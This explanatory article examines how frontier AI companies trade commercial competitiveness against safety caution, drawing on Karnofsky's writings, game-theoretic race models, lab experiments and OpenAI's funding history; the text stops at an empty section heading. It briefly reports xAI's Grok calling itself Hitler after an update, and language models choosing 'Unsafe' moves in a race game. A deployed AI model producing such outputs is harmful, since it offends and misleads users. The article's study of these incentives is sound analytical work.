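# Commercial success and caution at frontier AI companies

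## Why frontier AI companies need money, researchers and leading models, and why caution costs them

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best-known Western examples. Senior people at several of these companies have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they still compete to build it. Competing takes money, skilled researchers and models that customers will choose over a rival's. Caution here means any step that lowers the risk of serious harm but reduces speed, sales or capability, such as longer testing, a pause in training or a release to only a few chosen customers. It uses up the same money and researchers' time that competing requires.

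Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy and a former OpenAI board member, described this conflict in *What AI companies can do today to help*, published on his blog Cold Takes in February 2023. Most of the essay is advice on being careful, but near the end he adds that a company must also succeed at "fundraising, recruiting, and generally staying relevant", which includes being able to build cutting-edge systems. In his view, the company therefore has to trade success against caution all the time. He wrote little about how to succeed because he expected companies to work on that without his help.

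A footnote to the essay discloses that Karnofsky's wife worked at Anthropic, had previously worked at OpenAI and held equity in both. She is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in early 2025. He described the tightrope and is also a leading defender of one company's attempt to walk it, so readers have to weigh his arguments with that in mind.

### How the three needs feed one another

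Frontier AI companies need capital first, because it pays for compute, which includes the chips, data centres and electricity they use to train and run their models. According to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), AI developers have announced data-centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers are betting that computing power will remain important.

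A company needs researchers as well as compute to build a leading model. Bengio and colleagues note that recent gains come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. Researchers have to invent those techniques and get them to work, and they need compute to test their ideas at full scale. Apart from salary, a company with many chips can offer them experiments that a university or a smaller firm cannot.

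Leading models then bring in revenue. At least 700 million people used the leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to the same report, and many of them can easily switch to a better system. The models also bring influence, because officials who want to know what AI can do, or what a rule would cost, ask the companies that build the strongest systems. Revenue and influence attract more capital and researchers, and the company can start on a larger model.

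The same loop can run in reverse. Suppose a company holds back a finished model for six months while its rivals release theirs. It loses six months of sales. It may also raise less money, order fewer chips and lose some researchers who want to work on the best models, so that its next model starts from further behind. How much caution costs depends heavily on how strong these later effects are. If a lead in AI reinforces itself, one long delay could put a company out of contention for good; if followers catch up easily, a company can pause and come back. Karnofsky did not claim to know which is right. When he spoke to 80,000 Hours for *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* in July 2025, he said that Anthropic might or might not still be a frontier company in a few years. (80,000 Hours is a careers-advice organisation, and Open Philanthropy is its largest donor.)

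### What caution costs and how it can pay

Delay is the most visible cost of caution. A model earns the most while it is ahead of its competitors, and each week of extra testing shortens that period. Safety research also takes staff and compute, and chips running an experiment on deception cannot serve paying customers at the same time. Security measures slow down a company's own engineers. Anthropic, for example, has limited how fast data can leave its systems to make it harder for a thief to copy a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model).

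A careful company may have to turn customers away or ask them to accept terms they dislike. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours, for example, that many business customers use AI models on condition that the developer deletes every interaction. If an AI system did serious damage, investigators might have no logs and might never learn that an AI was responsible. Keeping the logs is technically easy, but customers have legitimate reasons for wanting privacy, and a company that insisted on keeping everything would lose some of them to a rival.

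Caution also means giving up some publications and demonstrations. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky argued that the fewer flashy demonstrations and breakthrough papers a company puts out, the better, because hype attracts money and with it incautious competitors. He admitted that this involves tricky trade-offs. Companies also use striking demonstrations to persuade investors to fund them and researchers to join.

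Some caution brings in enough money to cover its cost. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop it, and it spread through the industry because it made models more useful. Fewer failures also help sales more generally. Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption.

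Recruitment may be the largest benefit of caution. People in the field call the extra effort that a careful company puts into safety a "safety tax". Karnofsky says Anthropic can sustain this effort because many of its best people joined wanting to make it. In his account, their talent puts the company ahead, and that lead gives it room to do more safety work. He added that a company should spend heavily at the start to make a safety measure cheap to run later, as subsidised research eventually made solar power cheap.

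The penalty for carelessness is less dependable. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky for 80,000 Hours, raised the case of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which had begun to identify itself as Hitler after an update that summer. The press covered the story widely, but as far as Wiblin could tell, xAI went on hiring. Karnofsky conceded that some companies would care less than others. Commercial incentives are better at discouraging failures that customers notice and hold against the company than at preventing a rare disaster whose victims are mostly not customers.

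### Outside investors and parent companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have funded their growth through successive rounds of outside investment, as well as revenue from customers. At each round, investors compare the company with its rivals and can put their money elsewhere, so a delay shortly before a round is especially costly. Employees who hold shares are affected too, because each round sets a new value for their shares.

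Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which can pay for training with income from search and advertising. Meta finances its AI work mainly from advertising. Neither has to convince new investors every year that its latest model is the best, and neither would go bankrupt if a model came out six months late. xAI is somewhere in between. It began with outside investors and is now part of SpaceX, whose rocket and satellite-internet business is far smaller than Alphabet's or Meta's business, so it has less income to fall back on.

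A rich parent company can more easily absorb the financial losses from caution, but its wealth gives no one a reason to be cautious. Alphabet has to defend its search business against chatbots, and its other divisions want the same chips as its AI division. Shareholders in a listed parent may ask why so much spending has produced so little. Executives outside the AI division may also decide whether to wait. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has the final say because he controls a majority of the votes. Unlike a division of a large corporation, an investor-funded company can at least choose investors who accept its aims.

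In an ordinary corporation, shareholders choose the directors, who choose the chief executive. The leadership has legal duties to the shareholders, who could sue if the company declined to release a profitable but dangerous system. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky therefore recommended other structures, such as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, or a company controlled by a nonprofit. He also advised companies to screen investors and new staff for willingness to accept hard decisions, and to tell employees in advance what those decisions might be, because employees who own shares could be angry if the company gave up a large profit.

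He wanted companies to decide early under what circumstances they would stop training more powerful models, whom they would tell if they thought a model was dangerous, and when they would go to the government. He favoured public or internal commitments on these points but thought they should generally not be binding, because nobody can foresee the situation in enough detail. Even a non-binding commitment would make the right decision more likely.

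A company that turns down investors and applicants who mainly want a return has less money and fewer people to choose from, and it needs both to stay at the frontier. Karnofsky has become less confident in unusual corporate structures. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that he had once been keen on them partly because so little else seemed solid. By then he regarded Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake that elects a majority of the company's directors, as an ongoing experiment that guarantees nothing.

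### The argument for taking part

People who fear AI may still have reason to build it, even though caution puts a company at a disadvantage. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris 2023), Karnofsky makes the case for what he calls a successful, careful AI project, a company that stays competitive and uses its position to reduce risk. Such a company could spend its earnings on safety research using the most capable models, which outsiders often cannot study closely. It would have a say in how governments regulate AI, and it would train people who later become influential elsewhere. If it built very powerful systems before others did, it could use them to make later systems safe, whereas a less careful company might use them only to move faster.

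By 2025 he had grouped the benefits differently. He was most excited about engineering, where a company takes safety measures that seem too expensive, makes them cheap, and shares them with the rest of the industry. His example was Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions. A frontier company can also publish what it learns from observing its own models in use, which helps even if no rival changes anything.

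The remaining benefit is the race to the top, the claim that a careful company can lead its rivals to copy its safety practices. This would happen mostly through recruitment. If good researchers prefer responsible employers, other companies must become more responsible to hire them, and those companies may come up with measures the first company never thought of. This works only while researchers hold that preference and act on it. Karnofsky suggested that of every ten talented people who care about safety, eight or nine should go to the most responsible company they can find, and one or two to the others. If most of them went to the worst companies to improve them from within, those companies would gain the recruiting advantage.

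There is some evidence that practices spread. In 2023, Karnofsky and the evaluation organisation METR helped develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy, a document in which a company states what safeguards its models will need as they become more capable. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated documents of this general type in 2025. Imitation and competition for staff probably explain part of that, but governments had also asked for such documents at the Seoul summit in 2024, so it is unclear from the count how much of the change came from a race to the top. It is also impossible to tell from a published framework how strictly a company will follow it.

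Wiblin questioned whether any of this matters if one reckless company can cause the disaster alone. Karnofsky replied that the side with most of the resources usually wins, just as police mostly keep order even though criminals accept fewer constraints. He said that if the leading companies took even moderate precautions, their AI systems could help detect and stop dangerous ones. He accepted that this argument fails if the least careful company is also the most advanced. The hardest case for him is biological weapons, where a small group might do harm that a much larger one could not prevent.

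### Objections, and how Karnofsky answers them

Any company, including a new one, can justify racing if its founders believe they are somewhat more responsible than their competitors. That belief also sets no point at which to stop. Karnofsky has acknowledged that until systems are dangerous, a company can always say it must raise money and move fast today to do good later. A company can use similar reasoning even after systems become dangerous. In its 2026 policy, whose drafting Karnofsky led, Anthropic argues that a company that slowed down alone would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit", according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

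He advises outsiders not to put weight on any single promise or governance mechanism. They can judge a company by its whole record of decisions, compared with those of its competitors, or they can decline to trust any AI company, which he considers perfectly reasonable. He told 80,000 Hours that he personally would halt development if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause would achieve, and whether governments and rivals would respond or laugh and carry on. That question is sensible, but asking it when the evidence is weakest leaves the decision to pause partly in the hands of the least cautious competitors.

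Critics also argue that a careful company speeds up the race it worries about by joining it, because another strong competitor gives the others a reason to release sooner and its success shows investors that newcomers can reach the frontier. Economists have modeled this kind of pressure formally. Karnofsky took the objection more seriously in mid-2022 than after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, when he judged that one more competitor would add little to a rush already under way.

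In 2025 he went further and rejected the idea that AI companies all want to slow down but are afraid to do so alone. He said that too many of the people involved do not believe in the risks or do not mind them. If Anthropic withdrew, he said, its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to hire people who want to win. He expected that if everyone who shared his fears left the industry, progress would slow only slightly, and he thought the world would be worse off on balance. He still said that slower progress would be better, and that the world would probably pause if everyone thought as he did.

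Wiblin answered that the field had not always been so crowded. Around 2019 it consisted largely of OpenAI and DeepMind, whose leaders were more worried than many of today's competitors, so if one company had held back, another might well have done the same. Karnofsky partly agreed, but he thought the effect would have been moderate and that extra time was worth less then because few people knew how to use it. His reply is stronger about leaving the field in 2025 than about entering it in 2021, when Anthropic's founders made their choice. It also depends on his reading of what other executives privately want, and he said he would be embarrassed if they turned out to be secretly longing to slow down.

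People who own shares in a careful AI company also have a financial reason to believe that it must stay at the frontier. Wiblin put the stake of Karnofsky's family in the tens and possibly hundreds of millions of dollars, and said many of Anthropic's staff have the same conflict on a smaller scale. Karnofsky called the concern entirely legitimate. He said that he did not care about money but did not expect anyone to take his word for it. He wanted people to examine his arguments and allow for his incentives, as he tries to do with everyone else.

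The same worry came up when Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, readers discussed whether he ought to refuse equity. One reason to accept it is that a warning about AI may be more believable from somebody who stands to lose money if people heed it. But equity doesn't make shareholders more believable when they argue that the company should keep going, because their financial interests then coincide with their stated beliefs.

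Karnofsky offered a test in Cold Takes for judging a company's claim that a decision is good for humanity. He asks himself, "Could this same decision be justified by just wanting to commercialize successfully?" Training a chatbot to avoid toxic language doesn't impress him, because any company with customers would do it and it may not address the risks he worries about most. He doesn't dismiss commercially useful safety work, though. If caution attracts recruits or good publicity, enough people must care about the risks to make caution worthwhile for a company.

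The same recruits and publicity make the test hard to apply. A company that refuses a contract may gain staff who admire the refusal, and one that delays a model may gain a reputation for reliability, so people can find a commercial motive for almost any cautious act. It is more informative to look at how much the company expected to lose when it decided, and whether it had reason to think it would recover the money.

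## What economic models and experiments say about caution under competition

Economists and game theorists have modelled AI races to work out when companies will rush to build AI even though they fear it could cause a disaster. The best-known early example is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. The paper models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how much care to take, and its speed is its skill minus its care. The fastest team finishes first, and its level of care alone sets the probability that the AI is safe.

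How much care a team takes depends partly on how bad it thinks losing would be. A team that would be almost as happy to see a rival succeed has little reason to cut corners, while one that thinks losing is no better than a disaster will accept a high risk of disaster to win. Adding teams generally makes a disaster more likely, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

Teams' knowledge of how their skills compare also tends to raise the risk. Suppose two teams know they are exactly equal in skill, and neither gains anything if the other wins. The slightly less careful team wins, so each has a reason to take less care than the other, until neither takes any. Teams that don't know how they compare can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, so they have less reason to make one.

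### When two companies hold back without an agreement

The teams in Armstrong's model choose once and cannot react to one another, but real companies watch their rivals and can change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) therefore models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). Fudenberg and Koh wrote it after several heads of AI companies had called for pacing, which means developing AI more slowly than a company could so that safety work can catch up.

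In this model, safety is a threshold that rises at a constant speed g, between zero and one. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a risk that rises or stays the same as the firm moves further above the threshold. This risk is called the hazard, the rate at which a disaster arrives if none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α for each unit of its own progress and shrinks at rate β for each unit of its rival's, with α larger than β.

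Suppose both firms start level and exactly on the threshold. If they pace together at speed g, they run no risk and their profits grow at g(α − β). With a discount rate r, each unit of current profit is then worth

P = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

If they race together, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but a disaster may end them. A constant hazard λ works like extra discounting, so racing is worth

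R = 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing pays at least as much when its denominator is no larger than the one for racing. The discount rate appears in both and cancels, which leaves

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left-hand side is the danger that the firms avoid by pacing, and the right-hand side is the profit growth they give up. When the risk grows with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing worth the same amount.

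In an invented example with time measured in years, safety rises at half the firms' top speed, so g is 0.5, and α and β are 0.20 and 0.10. The cutoff is then 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, a hazard of 5 percent a year. With a discount rate of 25 percent, pacing is worth five years of current profit. Racing is worth 5.9 years of profit if the hazard is 2 percent, exactly five if it is 5 percent, and four if it is 10 percent.

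The firms may not pace even when both would be better off doing so. If they slow down together, each loses some growth but is hurt less by its rival's progress. A firm that slows down alone loses growth without that benefit, so its loss depends on α rather than α − β. This gives a second cutoff at (1 − g)α, which is 10 percent a year in the example.

An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies where neither firm can do better by changing only its own, and where each strategy depends only on the current position of the two firms and of safety. Below the 5 percent cutoff, the firms race, and no equilibrium has them pacing indefinitely if they start level on the threshold. Between 5 and 10 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other. Above the 10 percent cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing regardless of the situation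 is not, because even a firm whose rival always races would gain by slowing down for a while.

The middle region comes closest to the dilemma that AI executives describe. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will race whatever happens, slowing down costs the leader about 1.5 percent of the value of its future profits, a small loss but enough to make a profit-maximising firm race. If the rival would join it in pacing, slowing down is more profitable than racing.

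Greater danger, faster progress in safety and more patient firms all favour restraint in this model. But danger has this effect only if firms recognise it. Holden Karnofsky thinks many people in the industry don't believe in the risks. In the model, this means they see a hazard below the lower cutoff, where pacing cannot last. If safety starts far behind, the leader prefers to race on, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave the firm exposed to the risk in the meantime.

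Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Executives who also cared about everyone else would find pacing easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that nothing the firms do changes the speed of safety progress. Karnofsky's case for a careful company rests partly on the company's ability to speed up that progress through its own research, and in the model, faster safety progress does make pacing an equilibrium under a wider range of conditions. But the model cannot show whether taking part in the race speeds up safety progress enough to justify taking part.

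Companies also use models internally before releasing them, so rivals may see a firm's progress only after a delay. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds up a lead before anyone can respond. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails whatever the delay, and if it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay. In between, if the hazard has a ceiling below the upper cutoff, pacing survives only when the delay is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 5.5 percent a year, the paper's formula puts the longest delay pacing can survive at about six months. At 7 percent, it is almost two and a half years.

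Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that outside evaluators who can report on unreleased models may make restraint easier to sustain. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, knowing more about rivals tends to make things worse. The results differ because information about a competitor's progress helps only if companies can still respond to it. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to a rival's acceleration by racing themselves, and that prospect discourages the rival from accelerating.

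### How much of the speed comes from competition

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to estimate the size of competition's effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its compute to use for making models more capable. A catastrophe at any one company destroys the value of all three.

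Two forces make the companies go faster than they would under a common rule. One is the contest, in which arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. The other is the hazard externality, the part of the danger from one company's speed that falls on others. A company that speeds up counts only its own expected loss, which is a third of the three companies' combined loss. Harm to the public is not counted even under the common rule, which maximises only the companies' joint value.

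Gan measures both forces by asking how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a company accepts it. Under a common rule, the reduction only has to match the discount rate of 0.25 percent a month. A company deciding alone counts only a third of the benefit, so it requires three times the reduction, 0.75 percent. The contest adds 7.5 percentage points, for a total of about 8.3 percent a month. Racing companies therefore refuse delays that would be well worth it for the group.

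Gan's baseline results, with 5 percent of compute going to safety research in every row, are as follows:

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
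| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule would greatly reduce the risk, but companies would have to almost stop capability research for nearly six years while they went on serving customers. If they could delay by at most a year, the best common rule would still leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan also models every company giving a quarter of its compute to safety. Under the common rule, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 5.8 to 4.1 percent, but under racing the probability is still 53.6 percent, because the companies use part of the extra safety to go faster. For the same reason, he expects safety audits such as those in the White House Accord of September 2026 to lower the risk without slowing the race.

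Karnofsky and Rob Wiblin disagree about whether a careful newcomer makes the race worse. In Gan's baseline, a third company adds 22 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, a fourth adds six, and a fifth adds nothing. These figures fit both Karnofsky's claim that one more competitor matters little in a crowded field and Wiblin's reply that the field was not always crowded. But the increase stops at the fifth company only because four companies already use all the compute they can for research. If each new company brings its own source of danger, the total risk keeps rising in the cases Gan calculated. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, instead splits a fixed pool of resources among more developers, and according to Gan it also finds a shift towards speed.

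A company in this model can cut its research without falling very far behind. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of the compute spent on it. If a company devotes a share x of its compute to capability research instead of the usual 50 percent, it arrives after T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50%/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

The last bracket equals 1.828. For a company that halves its share to 25 percent, the square root is 1.414, so the right-hand side is 3.586 and T is 22.1 months. Halving the research delays the company by only about four months, partly because a slower company reaches each later stage with more compute than it would have had at full speed. If its two rivals keep their speed, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to about 27 percent.

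Gan finds that one company's restraint lowers the probability of catastrophe, but much less than a common rule would. If one company drops to the 0.06 percent share, its two rivals also slow down, from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would bring. If the company drops only to 10 percent, the rivals barely react and the probability falls to 68 percent. The rivals' reaction also depends on the size of the prize. With a smaller prize, they would respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up.

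These results probably understate how far restraint sets a company back. In Gan's model, a company's compute keeps growing no matter how slowly it does research. In practice, falling behind can cause a company to fall further behind, so a four-month delay could become much longer. The companies in the model also cannot change their plans partway through or respond when a rival does.

All the main inputs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured either. Gan also did not measure how strongly the market rewards arriving early. He assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research and chose a contest strong enough to make them do so. He acknowledges that this target largely determines his finding that the contest explains most of the difference between the demands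 of racing companies and those of a common rule.

His split of the catastrophe probability also depends on the order of the calculation. The contest accounts for 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule if he removes it first, but only 39 percent if he removes the hazard externality first. The two forces multiply each other because a company that ignores two thirds of the danger responds much more strongly to any prize, so there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them.

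Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule lowers the risk from 25 to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 points instead of 69. The contest accounts for 44 percent of the gap, averaged over the two orders, compared with 65 percent in the baseline. If the probability is below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality alone would push companies past the assumed level of research. He cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a probability of 5 to 10 percent, though those answers don't assume a takeoff at full speed. People who think a catastrophe is fairly unlikely therefore have little reason to rely on his estimate of the contest's effect.

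One of Gan's results conflicts with Karnofsky's advice that careful companies should publish fewer breakthroughs. If every company immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead and there would be no contest. Each company's research would also advance the whole industry, so each would weigh the full danger to the industry against its own gain, and research would slow to the same level as under the common rule. This result holds only if every company publishes everything immediately. A company that publishes while its rivals keep their findings private helps them catch up, and Gan leaves out foreign competitors, who would also read the papers.

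### People and language models in a race game

The models assume that firms calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in a position similar to that of these firms in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other participant and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round.

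Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a rival who chose Safe and 2 against one who chose Unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

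The data did not support the main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance. People played Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and a separate test of risk appetite did not predict their choices. People in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, played Unsafe somewhat more often, by about a third of a standard deviation.

The pay-offs may explain why people reacted so little to the higher risk. Suppose a rival plays Safe for nine rounds, about the average length of a game. A player who also plays Safe every round expects 59 points. Playing Unsafe just once is enough to win the whole prize, and it carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. That raises the expected total to about 99 points, so players in every group had strong reasons to play Unsafe at least once.

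After the predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their rival had chosen it in the previous round.

The effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is weaker, and the evidence for it is thin. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out the player's first move. It also did not hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. In the preregistered analysis, neither the rival's last move nor the size of the lead was quite significant. It is plausible that players copy their rival's last move, and this fits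 what other experiments have found in repeated games, but it needs a new test designed for it.

The experiment also left out the harm that one player's risk-taking can do to rivals and the public, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks. Every participant had a competitor, so the researchers could not compare behaviour with and without competition.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, seven models chose Unsafe between 17 and 83 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for people. GPT-5-nano was the most cautious, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, while three Gemini models were the least cautious. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54 percent, but its games did not otherwise resemble people's. People varied widely in how they played, while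 most of the models kept to a few patterns.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. When they showed it the immediate consequences of each choice, its share of Unsafe moves rose from 52 to 61 percent, though the game had not changed. In races with more players, GPT-5-nano was more likely to choose Unsafe when it was behind. When the researchers told it that it was playing a risk-loving executive, it was more likely to choose Unsafe when it was ahead. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for people in this experiment, and a worse one for companies.

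A laboratory game can still test whether a suggested mechanism works. If people match a rival's risky move regardless of their general taste for risk, replacing a reckless chief executive with a careful one may not end a race. But a game cannot measure how large the effect is in the industry. The participants were strangers who could not talk, sign agreements or ask a government to step in, and each game lasted about ten rounds. AI companies have boards, customers and employees who can object, and they take months over decisions they may have to defend in public.

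### Customers who pay for safer models

Competition can also make products safer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzes a market in which one company supplies an AI model to several firms competing for the same consumers. The paper's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay for a model that makes fewer such mistakes.

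Both the supplier and the agencies can reduce accidents by training the model on more safety data, although each extra batch helps less than the one before. An agency with fewer accidents can serve customers at a lower cost and take business from its competitors. It does not count their losses, so competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. In Gan's race, by contrast, companies take business from one another by being faster.

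The supplier also gains, even though Tsoy assumes that accidents do not hurt it directly. A safer model is worth more to the agencies, which bargain with the supplier over the price. But the supplier does not receive the full value of the improvement, so it may invest too little. A legal minimum level of safety would raise investment. A very strict minimum would also reduce profits and might drive the supplier out of the market.

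Tsoy limits his conclusions to smaller errors and excludes catastrophic risks. Most of his analysis assumes a single supplier, so it leaves out competition between frontier companies. It explains why a company might spend money to stop a chatbot from giving bad advice, but not why the same company would delay a well-liked model that could help somebody make a biological weapon.

Customers pay to avoid harms that they expect to bear themselves. If a model leaks an agency's data, the agency can complain, demand a lower price or choose another supplier. The victims of an engineered disease would mostly have no contract with the AI company and no way to pay it in advance for more care. Business customers might be among the victims, but each would count only its own share of the damage, just as Gan's companies count only their own share of the hazard. A customer who pays for a safer model also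 protects everyone who doesn't, so each customer has a reason to let others pay.

Liability law could make companies more cautious by making them pay for harm to outsiders. But a company can lose no more than it owns, so lawsuits deter it less once the potential damage exceeds its assets. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that market forces already encourage companies to prevent small risks and accidents involving their own products, but do too little to prevent catastrophes that harm outsiders. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurers could help by inspecting AI developers and charging careless ones more. He doubts that suitable insurance will appear by itself, and proposes that governments require developers to buy cover for catastrophic risks.

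## OpenAI's search for capital, from charity to public benefit corporation

In the race models, companies rush partly because the winner's prize is so large. OpenAI's founders tried to remove that prize by setting up a non-profit, which has no shareholders to pay, in December 2015. OpenAI (2015) announced that it would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Over the next ten years, it admitted investors, capped their returns and then abolished the cap. Each time, it said it needed more money than its existing structure could raise.

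OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Before the launch, Sam Altman, a co-founder and now the chief executive, wrote in a message that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a non-profit so that the technology would belong to the world. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which critics of the company published in 2025, quotes the message.

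Altman, Elon Musk and other backers pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, which expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations.

### The promise to stop competing

In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter setting out how it would pursue its mission. OpenAI warned in it that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

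In the terms of Armstrong's race model, OpenAI was saying publicly that it would not much mind losing to a careful rival. But the clause left the important judgements to OpenAI, because the Charter doesn't define a value-aligned project or say who decides how close one has come to building AGI. The Charter also says that OpenAI must be on the cutting edge, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

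There is no public record of OpenAI applying the clause. That doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, since it could always say that no rival was close enough to AGI or careful enough to deserve help. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that omit the promise, as Index.vn reported.

### How the profit cap worked

Donations could not pay for the computing power that OpenAI's researchers wanted. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders considered many ways to raise money, including a cryptocurrency. In early 2018 Musk proposed taking control, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. The other founders refused, and he left the board.

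In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) said it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure suited it. It created OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money and give employees a financial stake, but that limited its owners' returns. The non-profit's board, which then included Holden Karnofsky, controlled the new company.

Each investor could receive up to a fixed multiple of the money invested, and anything above that belonged to the non-profit. The multiple was 100 in the first round. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, on which the return would be capped at $1 billion. If the investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would get the other $500 million.

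A cap this high takes effect only if the company succeeds enormously. Some people worried at the time that OpenAI would end up like any other AI start-up. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds and negotiated them with each investor. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post, Altman said in 2021 that the multiples had fallen to single digits. At a multiple of six, for example, a $1 billion investment could return at most $6 billion.

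Outsiders could not check most of these figures. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI declined to disclose its cap when Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed the rules so that the original hundredfold cap would rise over time.

The other 2019 terms mattered more for any decision to hold back a model. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of the board could hold a stake in the company, and only members without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The board could therefore refuse a profitable release without breaking a duty to investors. OpenAI also had little business to protect at the time. It employed about 100 people and said it could do the most good by developing technology rather than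 commercial products.

### What investors asked for

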